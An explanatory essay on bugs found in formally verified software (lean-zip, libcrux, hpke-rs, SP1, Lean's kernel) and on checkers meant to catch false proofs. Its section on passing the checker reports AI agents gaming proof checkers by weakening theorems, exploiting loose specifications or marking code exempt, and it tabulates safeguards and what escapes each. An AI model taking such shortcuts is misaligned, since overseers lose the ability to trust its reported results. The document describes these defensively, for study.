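Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and specifically looked for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many protocol mistakes there. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the proofs prevented the bugs they were meant to prevent. The faulty connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long, which also made it manageable to test. The researchers built a toolkit for testing it that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

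### Unproved code beside the proof

AI-written software has failed in similar places. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib whose central theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which Claude searched the library for bugs. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzz tests in parallel for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two bugs outside the scope of the proof.

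One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first.

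The theorem doesn't explain the clean result for the rest of the library either, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send anything. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, credited Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any Lean program.

Unproved code had more serious consequences in cryptography. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified encryption library, and hpke-rs, which implements a standard for encrypting messages to a public key. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (February 2026) reported several flaws in the company's libraries. The worst involved nonces, numbers that an encryption program must never use twice with the same key. The hpke-rs library calculated them from a 32-bit counter, which returned to 0 without an error after 2^32 operations, about 4.3 billion, according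 to OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026). Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then forge messages or read them. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, although few applications are likely to encrypt that many messages under one key.

Unverified code can also make a program fail when the verified code it calls is correct. In one case, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error when it received a corrupted message, but the unverified code that called it crashed on any error, so a single bad message could stop the program. A line that handled the error properly was already there, but someone had commented it out.

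### Wrong assumptions about the machine

The other bug that Claude found through lean-zip was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To make room for n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. When n is 2^64 − 1, the largest value that a 64-bit computer can represent, the sum wraps round to 23, just as the OCaml factorial wrapped round at n = 30. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this.

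The bug affected every version of Lean 4 that existed at the time. Proofs about a Lean program are about its definition, in which numbers have no size limit and memory never overflows. They apply to the compiled program only if the compiler and runtime behave as the definition requires.

Cryspen's libcrux had a comparable fault in 2025. Its code for ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two types of ARM computer. Some ARM processors have special instructions for hashing, and libcrux contained substitute code for those that don't. The substitute code, which nobody had verified, passed the wrong arguments, so the hashes and everything calculated from them were wrong.

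Bhargavan (2026) replies to the criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* and admits introducing this bug. The newer ARM machines used for testing had the special instructions, so they never ran the substitute. Bhargavan, who was then Cryspen's chief research scientist, also acknowledges a flaw in an unverified wrapper but does not discuss the nonce problem. Bhargavan stresses that proofs cover only the verified modules, that everything else needs careful testing, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

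### Theorems that proved too little

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a key.

ML-KEM shortens whole numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. Both steps round a division to the nearest whole number, usually by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down. Shortening divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly added 1,664. Expanding divides by 2^d, so the specification should have added 2^(d−1), as the program did, but it added 1,664 again. For d = 1, it therefore expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0.

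A second specification left out a step of the encryption formula, although the program carried out that step correctly. The third mistake was a false lemma that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only one-bit numbers.

A working verifier should have rejected all of this, because no valid proof can show that a program matches a specification when the two give different answers. But Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, in one case because checking was slow. Bhargavan's statement still holds in a narrow sense, since the running code was right in the two cases where the specification was wrong, and Symbolic Software reported no wrong output from the third. Even so, the project's documentation listed the unchecked modules as verified.

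Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them four days later. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and have patience. Symbolic Software sells security audits, so it has an interest in finding fault, but an official advisory reproduced by OSV credits its researcher Nadim Kobeissi with first reporting the nonce problem. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

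SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that runs programs written for RISC-V processors and produces a cryptographic certificate that each run was correct, so others can trust the result without repeating the run. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that Lean proofs covered 62 of the machine's instructions, but *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete, correct proofs for only 51.

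The bug was in how SP1 handled JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to a new address. JALR adds two numbers, sets the lowest binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the result. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 didn't set the digit to 0 and then required the address to be a multiple of 4, so on a sum of 1,001 it crashed instead of producing a certificate. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the bug.

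The JALR theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded every case in which the missing step matters. Removing that assumption alone would not have revealed the bug, because the project had set out to prove that SP1 never certifies a wrong run, not that it can certify every correct one. The bug did not let anyone certify a false result. It could only stop a legitimate program from getting a certificate, and compilers almost never generate the jumps that trigger it. Succinct Labs fixed it in its next release.

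Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. Because of a copying mistake, one theorem about a comparison instruction required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. No table satisfies that, so the theorem was true but covered no cases, as with a precondition that no input meets. Four theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory used a specification for loading one byte. They also depended on unfinished lemmas, and three other instructions had no theorem. The comparison instruction itself was correct, and its intended theorem was easy to prove after the copying mistake was fixed.

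### A false proof that Lean accepted

In all these cases, either the proof checker had worked correctly or nobody had run it. In July 2026, however, a bug in Lean's kernel caused it to accept an invalid proof. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that relied on the bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, so the bug could be used to "prove" anything, including that a faulty program is correct.

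*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the cause to how the kernel handled certain data types. A Lean user can define a type in terms of itself, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a definition by building a simpler auxiliary type. If the original definition passed an argument to another type that never used it, the argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel didn't check it. A meaningless expression in that position was enough to derive a contradiction. De Moura emphasizes that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

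According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the bug affected every earlier release of Lean, and a proof that used it listed no suspicious axioms. An author was unlikely to trigger it by accident, because Lean normally checks what people write before passing it to the kernel. Exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition to the kernel without this check. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

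It wasn't the only such bug. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed one that a researcher had found at least six days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed three that turned up when AI systems were used to deliberately attack the kernel. AI has made it easier to write proofs and to find flaws in the programs that check them.

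### What a second checker adds

Running a second, independent checker is the standard protection against a faulty kernel. Kumar's false proof also passed one of these, a week-old version of nanoda. That version did not have Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed its bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

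In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and fails when the first car does. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence for second checkers. An AI specialized in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But The Lean Language Reference records a later false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

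How much a second proof checker helps depends on whether faulty proofs are accidental or deliberate. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about one in a million accidentally faulty proofs. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for a faulty proof that both accept. The attacker needs only one combination of bugs that lets such a proof through, however rarely ordinary proofs trigger it.

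A verified checker offers stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under close human supervision. Its theorem states that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm never accepts a contradiction. This guarantee does not slow it down, and it checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

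The trusted base has become smaller but hasn't disappeared. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip test had found a memory bug. A second verified checker, con-ron, uses the same algorithm in Rust, and an error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to occur in Rust's too. De Moura warns that the current method of running external checkers won't handle the largest projects people now propose, which would exceed a billion lines.

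### Passing the checker without doing the work

Developers often train an AI by rewarding it when a checker accepts its work. The reward is the same whether the AI did what people wanted or found another way to get its work accepted. Training makes rewarded behavior more common, so a shortcut that the AI first finds by chance can become a habit. An AI that is merely told to keep going until the checker accepts its work may also take a shortcut.

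Most agent shortcuts seen so far have been simple, such as weakening theorems, exploiting loose specifications and marking difficult code as exempt from proof. Attacks on the checker itself seem much rarer. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reported in *Riemann con leche* in December 2026 that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is one expert's experience, and it doesn't include any attempts he didn't notice. Kumar's disproof shows that a person with AI assistance can produce a working attack.

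The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends treating an AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. People write the theorem in a file that the AI can't change. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code. Outside the sandbox, it has the kernel check the proof again and confirms that the proved statement is the one in the file. Each safeguard blocks a particular shortcut:

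| Shortcut | Safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proving an easier statement | A fixed statement | A statement that was too weak from the start |
| Assuming what needs proof | A list of permitted axioms | An assumption inside the statement itself |
| Tampering with the checking process | A sandbox and a fresh check | A flaw in the sandbox |
| Exploiting a bug in the kernel | A second checker | A proof that exploits a bug in each |

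The list of axioms usually contains only the three standard ones, as in the example configuration in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*. Anything left unproved appears as an extra axiom, so the tool rejects it.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms behind a proof is useful. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an enormous position, the function's definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the proof as successful, but the list of axioms included an extra one for trusting compiled code, so anyone who allowed only the standard three would have rejected the proof.

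A list of axioms wouldn't have helped with SP1. The requirements that a sum be a multiple of 4 and that an entry be both 0 and 1 were part of the theorem, so Lean would not have reported them as axioms. Somebody had to read the statement and check whether its assumptions made sense, as the AI agent in Hicks's audit did.

### Protection and harm

People can read this record as a success for verification. The best evidence comes from the two early studies, because both compared verified software with unverified software of the same kind and found that the verified software lacked a common type of bug. Bhargavan describes a longer record for HACL*, a verified encryption library whose code Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Other bugs were mostly in the library's unverified code, which is about 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines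 of verified source. Bhargavan helped create HACL*, so this isn't an independent assessment, but Firefox and Linux developers have reviewed and tested the code extensively.

Users, however, depend on the whole product, including code that no proof covers, like the code that caused Signal's decryption failures. Calling software "formally verified" can also do harm if it persuades people to test less. Gunton warns that many technical readers think verification makes other checks unnecessary, yet a standard test suite found SP1's bug. Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified encryption code and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

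These readings are compatible because one is about the verified code and the other is about the whole product. The evidence supports the claim that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover, but it doesn't establish how much safer the product becomes, because none of these studies measured total harm to users with and without verification.

None of the failures resulted from undecidability. The fixes were short and ordinary, such as a larger counter, a corrected constant or an added check. Even a machine that could decide whether any program meets any specification would have missed most of these bugs. Nobody had written a specification for lean-zip's archive reader, and the machine would have confirmed SP1's empty theorem because it was true.
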